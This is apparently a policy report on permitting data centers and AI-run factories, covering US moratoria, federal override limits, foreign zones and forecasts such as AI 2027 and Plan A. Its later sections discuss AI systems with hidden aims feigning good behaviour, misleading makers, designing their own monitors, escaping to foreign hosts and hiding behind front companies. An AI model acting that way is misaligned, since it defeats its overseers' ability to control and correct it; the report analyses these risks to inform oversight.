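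President Trump's Executive Order 14318 revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which had required clean power and included some security requirements that IFP considered too weak. Trump's order attached no comparable security conditions to its fast permits and other benefits. Agencies could still write conditions into individual leases or loans, but the government can't trade a benefit for better security if it already gives that benefit to every large project.

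The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* that these zones lack ways for residents to hold companies to account, and that residents rarely receive the benefits. Its evidence concerns zones that offer tax breaks, so it applies best to plans that include large subsidies. A zone that only sped up permits would cost a town less money, but residents would have less time to learn about a project and object to it.

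Parts of the IFP plan would make this problem worse. The plan suggests that agencies could classify sensitive parts of an environmental review, which would make it harder for opponents to challenge the project in court. Agencies have good reasons to keep the layout of a secure data center secret, but classification could also hide the site's emissions from the people who breathe them, as secrecy did downwind of Hanford.

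### New York and Texas

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature voted for a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill, but on July 14 she signed an executive order with a threshold of 50 megawatts. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's environmental agency must set aside any application for a discretionary permit that it had not declared complete by July 14. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a general study of how data centers affect the state's power, water, air and neighborhoods.

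The order's moratorium does not cover local permits or routine state approvals that involve no judgment by officials. It also exempts facilities used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Davis Polk advises clients to consider shrinking their projects below 50 megawatts. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the largest data centers had not been going to New York anyway. Still, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025.

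ABC News reported that the pause would last up to a year, but Davis Polk describes it as indefinite because it depends on the study. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that agencies will use the study to judge the effects of data centers. In this respect, the study resembles the general review that Anthropic wanted from the federal government. If the study answers common questions about water and noise once, later projects could move faster. New York makes builders wait for the study, but Anthropic wanted federal agencies to write theirs while companies were still choosing sites.

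Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, reported on December 2 that the legislature's stricter bill was on its way to Hochul and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, had expected her to veto it by the end of the year.

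Texas acted three weeks after New York, and its pause probably affects more projects. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator to audit every data center seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Approvals would wait for the audits. Abbott said rising demand put the reliability of the power supply at risk, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays, though the directive left out many other projects.

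Other states have gone less far. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers, but found that most of the limits in force were local. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill.

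### City pauses and the November ballot

Memphis adopted its first moratorium on data centers more than two years after xAI's turbines arrived. An 18-month version failed in a 6–6 tie. On October 20, 2026, the city council passed a 135-day version by 7 votes to 5, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Counted from the vote, it ends in early March 2027. It gives the city time to write zoning rules on issues such as power, water, noise and backup generators, but it cannot affect xAI's turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

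Several other cities in Greenwood's report took similar steps.

| City | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Adopted a four-month pause in August while it wrote rules |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend a pause until June 30, 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho | Banned new "mega data centers" on November 10, with immediate effect |

Boise had no applications for such data centers when it imposed its ban, so the ban delayed nobody at the time. A local pause can also send a builder to the next town instead of stopping the project. The number of pauses is therefore a poor guide to how much less the country will build. But builders would find it harder to avoid pauses that spread across a region with good power lines and spare electricity.

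At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, a 135-day pause would cost a company that is ready to build a 100-megawatt data center about $200 million, unless it would have spent that time waiting for a grid connection anyway.

Voters were even less supportive of data centers than city councils. According to Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election guide cited by Greenwood, at least 50 local measures about data centers went on ballots in 13 states in 2026, 41 of them scheduled for the November 3 general election. By November 4, voters had decided 47. In 46 of those, they passed restrictions or rejected proposals that would have encouraged data centers.

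A measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, and places that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote, so the 46 results do not show that 98 percent of American communities oppose them. They do show that the industry rarely wins once a dispute reaches a vote. Companies that expect to lose a referendum may avoid towns where residents can easily call one.

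Polls give a better idea of national opinion. Harder reports that in a Gallup poll published in May 2026, roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own area, mainly citing environmental damage and the use of resources. Gallup asked about people's own neighborhoods, so some of the 70 percent may accept data centers elsewhere.

It is harder to measure how much construction local opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, searches public sources for disputed projects and adds up their announced costs. Its first report estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2023 and March 2025. A later report put the total for the second quarter of 2025 alone at $98 billion.

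These totals probably overstate the effect of local opposition. A $10 billion project adds $10 billion to the total whether opponents delay it by a month or by three years, and it stays in the total even if it later opens. Companies also announce some projects that they would never have finished anyway. Other projects that face opposition may be late because they are waiting for a transformer. But the totals also leave out projects that companies abandoned before announcing them. They are more useful as evidence that disputes became more common in 2025 than as a measure of lost construction.

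### What Washington can override

The president can't cancel Boise's ban or make Memphis approve a building. Cities and counties get their zoning powers from the states, and a federal agency can't override local zoning unless Congress has authorized it to.

| Power | Who normally holds it | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits on private land | Cities and counties | Offer federal land instead |
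| Major air permits | Usually the state, under federal rules | Loosen the federal rules, though states can usually keep stricter ones |
| Routes for power lines | State utility commissions | Approve lines that stay on federal land, or join a project as a partner |
| Grid connections | Utilities and grid operators | Set rules for most of the country, but not for most of Texas |
| Local tax breaks | States, cities and counties | Offer federal money instead |

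The Texas grid is largely separate from those of neighboring states, and federal regulators have little authority over connections to it. Abbott could therefore pause data centers through agencies that answer mainly to the state.

Anthropic recommends building power lines under a 2005 law that lets the Energy Department join private developers in such projects, and argues that the department can then approve the routes in place of state regulators. The law applies only in regions that two federal power agencies serve, but a 2021 infrastructure law gives the department similar powers. Anthropic also suggests that the government could, as a last resort, order a utility to connect a data center if national security required it.

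Building on federal land is the strongest way around a local ban, but it may protect a builder less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic says in its paper that a federal site frees a project from local zoning and shields it from other state restrictions. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), however, the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The justices assumed that a state could not dictate how land there was used, but ruled that it could limit environmental damage. A private data center on a military base would probably escape a city's zoning but still need a state air permit. In New York, that permit could be among those the governor has paused.

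Congress could go further and override local zoning for data centers nationwide. It has done this for interstate gas pipelines, whose builders can condemn private land once they hold a federal certificate. A similar law would need votes from members whose constituents had just voted to restrict data centers.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea plans to use special zones to draw data centers away from Seoul, where the grid is crowded. A law that took effect in 2024 requires users who want 10 megawatts or more to have their effect on the grid assessed. It also lets the government create zones where power producers can sell directly to nearby customers. The first zones, chosen in November 2025, included South Jeolla, a southwestern province with plenty of solar power. In July 2025 President Lee Jae-myung's office also announced plans for industrial parks that would run on renewable electricity,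 with cheaper power and as little regulation as possible.

The South Korean government can thus discourage data centers in a crowded area while encouraging them in one it has chosen. In the United States, by contrast, a governor can close a state to data centers while the president offers land for them on a military base there.

In January 2025, the British government announced its AI Growth Zones, starting with a site at Culham in Oxfordshire. Developers in these zones get help with planning permission and grid connections. National ministers can also overrule a local council on a particular project, and they have approved data centers that councils had refused, including one at Iver, west of London, in 2025. Campaigners sued, and in early 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error in approving the Iver project.

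## Would governments help a buildout directed by AI?

No government has yet had to decide whether to approve an AI-directed buildout, meaning large-scale construction of factories, power plants or data centers that AI systems mainly plan and manage. In the cases so far, people chose the sites, signed the applications and were responsible for the results. The evidence about AI-run industry therefore comes from forecasts, and most forecasters have given more thought to how fast machines could build than to who would permit the construction.

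### What forecasters assume about permission

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, governments give AI-run factories almost all the help they could use. By mid-2028, an AI called Agent-5 has convinced the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AI makes the same argument about the United States to leaders in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones for factories and laboratories, where AI "acts as central planner and red tape is waived." By the end of the year they are making a million robots a month, and in 2029 the zones spread around the world.

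The scenario has little about permits beyond that phrase. It doesn't specify which laws the governments waive, whose land they use or what the neighbors do. The waivers come late, after Agent-5 has spent months advising most senior officials, so the AI already has political influence when it needs permission. Other regulators stay slow, and new medicines still move through the Food and Drug Administration at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed."

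Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed permits more directly in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to eventually run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He blamed permitting, utility regulation and environmental review for stretching projects from a few years to a decade, and called for broad deregulation so the largest data centers could be built in America. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examined how such a project might work. They warned that the country might have to break ground on a secure gigawatt-scale data center "within months." But they found that replacing the data center's Chinese-made components would take years, a delay that faster permits would not shorten.

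Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, focuses more on growth than on permits. In its paper *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases of an "industrial explosion": AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might build industry fastest even if others reach human-level AI first. Permission could be one reason, since such governments can more easily clear land and silence objectors. But they can also more easily refuse a project that threatens their power.

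In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) accepts that regulation will slow the spread of robots but doubts that it could stop them. He argues that if one American state bans them, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States bans them, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and he concludes that someone would allow it.

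In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China would agree to slow AI development, confine AI-run industry to special zones that both countries monitor, and limit how fast they make robots. In *AI 2027* a factory moves into a zone to escape the rules, whereas under Plan A it would face more inspection there. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

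Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower pace. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology," they argue that a powerful technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, and that adapting to electricity took decades. They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation. Their argument is mainly about existing organizations adopting AI, and less about construction permits. But an AI-run chemical plant would need approval for both its construction and its use of AI, because a state could let a company build the plant and still require people to operate it.

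### How much delay a fast economy could absorb

Binder's growth model gives a rough idea of how much permits matter. The figures below, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assume that the automated economy reinvests everything it makes, keeps wartime working hours and gets its machines instantly.

| Average time that capital in structures sits idle | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
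| 3 months | 11.4 months |
| 6 months | 12.2 months |
| 1 year | 13.9 months |
| 2 years | 17 months |

Binder thinks robot crews could finish a large factory in three to six months. A six-month build ties up capital for about three months on average, because the builder spends the money gradually. A month spent waiting for a permit after the factory is finished is worse than a month of building, because all of the capital is idle. Tesla's Berlin plant may have waited up to five months for its permit after it was finished. If every structure in this economy waited five months after a six-month build, output would double in about 12.7 months instead of 11.4.

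Delays before construction starts could matter even less. An AI planning to build a thousand factories next year could apply for approval now, while building this year's factories. A one-year approval process would then postpone the first factories by a year but would not slow growth after that.

This works only if permit offices can keep up. If output doubled every year and factories stayed the same size, officials would face 32 times as many applications after five years. If they could approve only a fixed number each year, builders could add only that many factories, and growth would stop being exponential. Companies would probably respond by applying to build much bigger factories, as Tesla did when it added a battery plant to its Berlin application.

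Slow permits thus hold back a fast-growing economy far less than a limit on their number or a refusal to grant them. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder estimates that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible if regulation means delays and extra costs, but it doesn't follow if a government refuses to allow the factories.

### Why governments might agree

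The strongest reason to expect help is fear of a rival. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and production can be turned into weapons. Leaders who believed this would think that each month of environmental review helped the other side. In the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) similarly warns that competition between the United States and China could bring rapid automation before governments have coherent policies for it. Governments have acted on fear before without needing to be sure that the danger was real. The American government gave Hanford what it needed because it feared a German bomb, and Germany cut short its reviews in 2022 because it feared a winter without gas.

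Money also gives governments a motive to help, even without a war. According to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026), South Korea plans a special law this year to create zones for semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI" (robots and other machines that AI controls). An AI-directed buildout would need these industries. President Lee Jae-myung asked officials to cut regulations and carry out administrative steps in parallel. Samsung and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won for the chip cluster alone, and Lee ordered a military airport's functions moved by 2028 to support it.

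Smaller countries may offer even more, as Binder's argument predicts. Oman has an AI zone with a ten-year corporate tax holiday, which some projects can extend to 30 years, according to Oman Observer's *From hydrocarbons to algorithms*. Companies there can be fully foreign-owned, apply for permits at a single office and get work permits for foreign technical staff in five days. A company that used an AI planner would benefit from these terms as much as any other, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

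Officials might also agree because AI systems had given them good advice before. An official whose AI adviser had been right about budgets, epidemics and elections for several years would find it hard to reject its advice about a factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that an often paralyzed political system could carry out its ambitious program because trustworthy AI forecasters would convince voters and politicians that the plan would work and that the alternatives were worse. In *AI 2027*, though, officials trust an AI for much the same reasons, and it uses their trust to take over. An official could not tell from good advice on other subjects whether an AI was trustworthy or planning to do the same.

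### Why they might refuse

Local governments and courts can stop a project that national leaders support, and most feel less pressure from foreign rivals. American voters have sided against data centers in almost every local referendum, and the complaints so far have mostly been about power, water and noise. A robot factory that threatened people's jobs would give them another reason to object. Even *AI 2027* assumes that the public dislikes the leading AI company, with 25 percent approving and 60 percent disapproving, though the president in the story goes ahead anyway. A real president would need an act of Congress to override local zoning on private land, and some members would have to defend their votes at home.

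Binder's own forecast suggests that public support would be hard to win in the first years. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Total production would take several years to double, because today's economy has so few of the machines needed. Factories might hire more people during the boom, which would help win support, but voters would be paying more for a car or a new roof long before cheap goods arrived.

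The law also has to adapt to robots in ordinary workplaces. Séb Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, criticized Plan A's economic model for moving "far too quickly" from capable AI to robots that are reliable, "legally deployable" and fitted into organizations. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticism in full and replies that he did not engage with the reasons already given at length for expecting rapid adoption. But an argument that adoption would be profitable does not settle whether it would be legal, and the two sides largely fail to address each other's arguments on that point.

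Binder may also be too quick to conclude that one willing country would be enough. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that a young robot economy would depend heavily on shipments from the human economy. Oman could approve a robot factory tomorrow, but the factory would need advanced chips, which only a few plants in the world can make. The countries that controlled the chips could refuse to sell them. Their refusal would matter less as the new economy began making its own parts.

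Local vetoes could weaken over time too. Binder observes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence. A council that blocks a factory today can count on some sympathy from politicians who need its residents' votes and taxes. If robots supplied most of a government's revenue and weapons, the council would have less to bargain with. If local opposition does restrain AI-run industry, it will therefore probably do so mainly in the early years.

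Whether help would come in practice also depends on whom the AI works for and what the government knows about it.

### When AI works openly for a government

If a government wanted AI to plan its factories, it would be helping its own project. The U.S. government would probably start on federal land, use priority ratings to get equipment ahead of other buyers, and ask Congress for waivers like the one for border barriers. It would describe its reasons as military, whether or not they were, because courts and Congress defer most on national security.

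Forecasters sometimes assume that presidents have more power than current law gives them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, if necessary, to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to the leading one. The act would let the government put the leading company's orders first, but it no longer allows seizures. *AI 2027* does concede that a takeover would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies resisted. In an emergency, Congress could restore the power to seize property within days, unless enough members opposed it.

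The government would also have to decide how much authority to give the AI. It could waive environmental review for a robot factory and still require an engineer to approve the design, an officer to authorize each new production line, and a separate group to control the shutdown system. Harris and Harris argue that a national project would need controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. Such controls would slow an AI planner that could redesign a factory overnight, and people who wanted speed would push to remove them. In *AI 2027*, humans formally make the high-level decisions but almost always accept the AI's recommendations.

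This kind of help could end if voters elected a president who opposed the project, a court found that a waiver exceeded the law, or an agreement with the rival removed the reason for haste. Germany's second gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven opened well behind schedule, after the danger of a shortage had passed. However, a program that had already built its factories would need little more help, and its generals would by then depend on what the factories made.

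### When AI manages construction for a company

A company that used AI to run its construction projects would apply for the same permits as its competitors. An air regulator reviews a plant's expected emissions regardless of who planned the project, and might not know that an AI had chosen the site, hired the contractors and scheduled the cranes. In most places a licensed engineer or architect has to sign the building plans, and the company remains responsible if the plans are wrong.

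Government help for such a company would therefore look much like the federal sites and special zones that AI companies already want. OpenAI has also called for national AI rules to replace differing state rules (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A firm with a capable AI planner could also benefit more from existing rules. It could search thousands of towns for spare grid capacity, friendly officials and weak permit rules, or design each plant to stay just under the threshold for a stricter permit, as one Texas power project has done.

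Local governments would have less reason to help once robots did the work. In Brandenburg, state politicians could point to Tesla's jobs whenever residents complained about traffic and water. An automated factory might offer a few dozen jobs, and if robots also built it, local workers wouldn't get a construction boom either. To win over a town, the company would have to pay it directly through taxes or a share of the profits. Some towns would accept that, but people can distrust a promise of future payments more easily than they can distrust a job.

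Regulators, neighbors and courts could all end the arrangement, as they can with any company. The most likely trigger might be an accident, layoffs in a nearby city, or a lawsuit like the NAACP's against xAI. The company could ask the national government to protect it, as the Justice Department tried to do for xAI, especially if the military used its products. The company would also have a legal identity, assets and executives that a court could act against, which makes this case much easier to handle legally than one in which nobody knows what the AI is trying to do.

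### When AI pursues aims its hosts would reject

Governments would not knowingly help an AI that meant to take power from them, but they might not know its aims. It would then get whatever help a government or company would give to an AI it trusted. Cotra argues that AI systems need people until they can maintain their own power supply. If so, such an AI has a strong reason to behave well until then. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* mostly follows the rules for this reason, and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. A long record of honest permit applications would therefore be weak evidence about an AI's aims.

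Suspicion of the AI would be the most likely reason for governments to stop helping, but they might not act on it. In *AI 2027*, monitoring turns up signs that Agent-5's predecessor is misleading its makers. The company continues because China is only months behind, and a few months later the president turns down a treaty that would pause the race. The evidence against Agent-5 stays circumstantial, and people who warn about it lose credibility as their predictions fail. The scenario is fictional, but its logic is sound, because the rivalry that led a government to waive its rules would also be a reason to keep the factories open after the first warning.

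Governments can act quickly when they are alarmed. Binder mentions that days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on it. It would be harder to shut down a network of factories that supplied the army and paid for public services. Even in a dispute that was only about air pollution, xAI kept its Mississippi turbines running for more than a year despite complaints and a lawsuit. But a government that believed it was facing an AI takeover would not wait for a permit hearing. It could cut the electricity, block deliveries or send in troops, as long as people still controlled those things.

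An AI that had lost its host's trust might look for a new host. The intelligence agencies in *AI 2027* worry that a rogue AI could escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. *AI 2027* compares this to the conquistador Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with its local enemies and then destroyed the city. Binder's observation that someone would say yes applies here too. A weak or isolated government might accept the bargain even if it suspected the AI's motives, expecting to gain weapons or wealth before it suffered the consequences.

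A hostile AI could also try to do without government help by hiding behind front companies and keeping each project small. This would be much slower, and large data centers are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports a Plan A estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips from their power use and sales records. A factory's purpose is harder to identify, because a plant that makes electric motors looks the same whether the motors are for washing machines or robots.

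### What AI changes in the permit office

AI can already speed up some of the paperwork. In trials that the British government reported in 2025, a tool called Extract turned old planning records and maps into digital data in about three minutes per record, a task that usually took planning staff one to two hours. Digitizing records is a small part of a planning decision, but a permit involves many similar tasks. Software can check whether an application is complete, find contradictions between its chapters, run air-pollution models and sort public comments by subject. Faster reading would have greatly helped the authorities that reviewed Tesla's enormous German application.

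Other steps take a fixed amount of time no matter what software the office uses. The law usually gives the public a set period to comment, generally at least 30 days for a major American air permit. Mississippi approved xAI's permanent plant in 55 days, and would still have needed at least 30 if it had done everything else instantly. Some projects also need a season of wildlife surveys or a year of air measurements.

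A legislature can shorten these periods, as Germany did for its gas terminals. An AI that wrote better applications would strengthen the case for shorter periods, since officials would have fewer mistakes to find. But residents also need time to hear about a project, discuss it and decide whether they mind. Even if AI helped them understand a 500-page application in an evening, they would still need time to agree on what to do.

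AI could slow some permits by making it easier to redesign projects. Tesla's German permit took so long mainly because Tesla changed its plans. An AI planner might avoid this by getting the design right before applying, but it might also find a better layout every week. If a company submitted every improvement, its application could remain incomplete indefinitely, so it would have to settle on a design.

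Opponents can use AI too. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and then writes the objection. Residents who can't afford a lawyer can now raise detailed legal points. If AI had turned each of the 813 objections in the last round on Tesla's German plant into ten well-argued pages, it would have added more than 8,000 pages to the file. If officials had then missed one sound argument, a court might have had grounds to send the permit back.

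Officials would need AI to read all this, so the two sides could end up exchanging arguments written by software while the people nominally in charge read summaries. Judges may then have to decide whether an agency has considered an objection that no person there read. An agency that didn't check its software's work could also lose a case because the software had invented a fact or overlooked a comment.

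AI would probably save the most time on projects that few people oppose, because most of their delay comes from paperwork. On a contested project, the time saved in drafting could be spent answering stronger objections. AI could also help neighbors like those around xAI's turbines, who had no public air-quality modeling to examine before the turbines arrived. A neighborhood group could use AI to run its own model from the turbines' specifications and local weather, though it would still need the company or the state to disclose what was planned.

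### Permits as a checkpoint on AI-run industry

A government worried about AI-run factories could use permits to control them. It already decides whether a plant may open, and it could add questions that no air regulator asks today. Before receiving power, land or chips, the builder would have to say who can change what the factory makes, whether people can shut it down without the AI's cooperation, and whether the factory could build more like itself.

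Plan A develops this idea further than the other forecasts. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, the participating countries would cap their production of robots and computing hardware at four times the previous year's level. The United States' cap for 2032 would be 80 million robots, and companies would trade the permits for around $200,000 each. A permit would cost far more than a mass-produced robot, which Binder expects to cost about $30,000.

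Companies would still buy at that price. Binder estimates that a robot working around the clock could do about $260,000 of work a year at a wage of $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks without a permit and in almost eleven months with a $200,000 permit. If competition from robots halved the value of their work, it would take about 21 months, which is still a good return on a factory machine. The cap would therefore hold back the buildout more than the high price would, because it limits the number of permits however much companies offer. The reviewer expected an even higher price.

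At that price, all 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion. Krier objected that Plan A would make governments depend on such "scarcity rents," the profits that come from limiting supply. Citizens would receive a dividend from the proceeds of AI, so a government would find it painful to stop issuing permits, even after a serious warning about the AI running the factories. Krier also feared that a state with so much control over technology would use it for repression. Plan A responds that the president can already interfere with AI companies as he pleases, and that the plan would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the companies and regulators are doing. This would make abuse easier to notice, but it would not remove the state's new powers.

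Negotiating the cap could be harder than enforcing it, and the reviewer calls it the hardest part of the deal. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while a limit based on existing numbers would lock that lead in. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot, and each would want a definition that left out whatever it made best. A humanoid machine clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a self-driving excavator or a car plant with a fully automated assembly line does.

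Chips would be an easier place to start, because a few factories make all the advanced ones and inspectors can watch those factories. Hundreds of factories could learn to make robots, which need motors, batteries, metal and sensors, much as cars do. But a robot that replaces skilled workers also needs a lot of computing, either on board or in a data center, so a country that controlled the chips could limit how many robots did useful work even if it lost track of the robots themselves.

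The timing of a government review matters as much as its rules. Few people expected officials to refuse Tesla's Berlin factory when it was nearly finished. An AI-directed buildout would move faster and involve more money, so a review at the end would be even weaker. A government would do better to decide before construction and keep leverage over the plant afterward, as Shanghai did with Tesla through its land contract. For an AI-run factory, that leverage might come from a power line that people outside could switch off, or an essential part that the factory was not allowed to make itself.

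Permit inspectors can count robots, measure power use and test a shutdown switch, but an AI with hidden aims would cooperate with all three checks, so the checks would not establish what it wanted. Inspectors also could not safely leave the work to other AI systems without knowing whether those could be trusted. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 designs much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. A cap on robots would limit the harm the factories could do even if inspectors misjudged the AI's motives.

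Governments may adopt the first such limits for largely unrelated reasons. The reviewer of Plan A expects American politicians to face pressure for something like a robot cap before 2031, mainly to protect jobs, and thinks the Chinese government will face less. An American cap would slow AI-run industry only in the United States, and it would give companies the same reason to build elsewhere that xAI had when it crossed into Mississippi.
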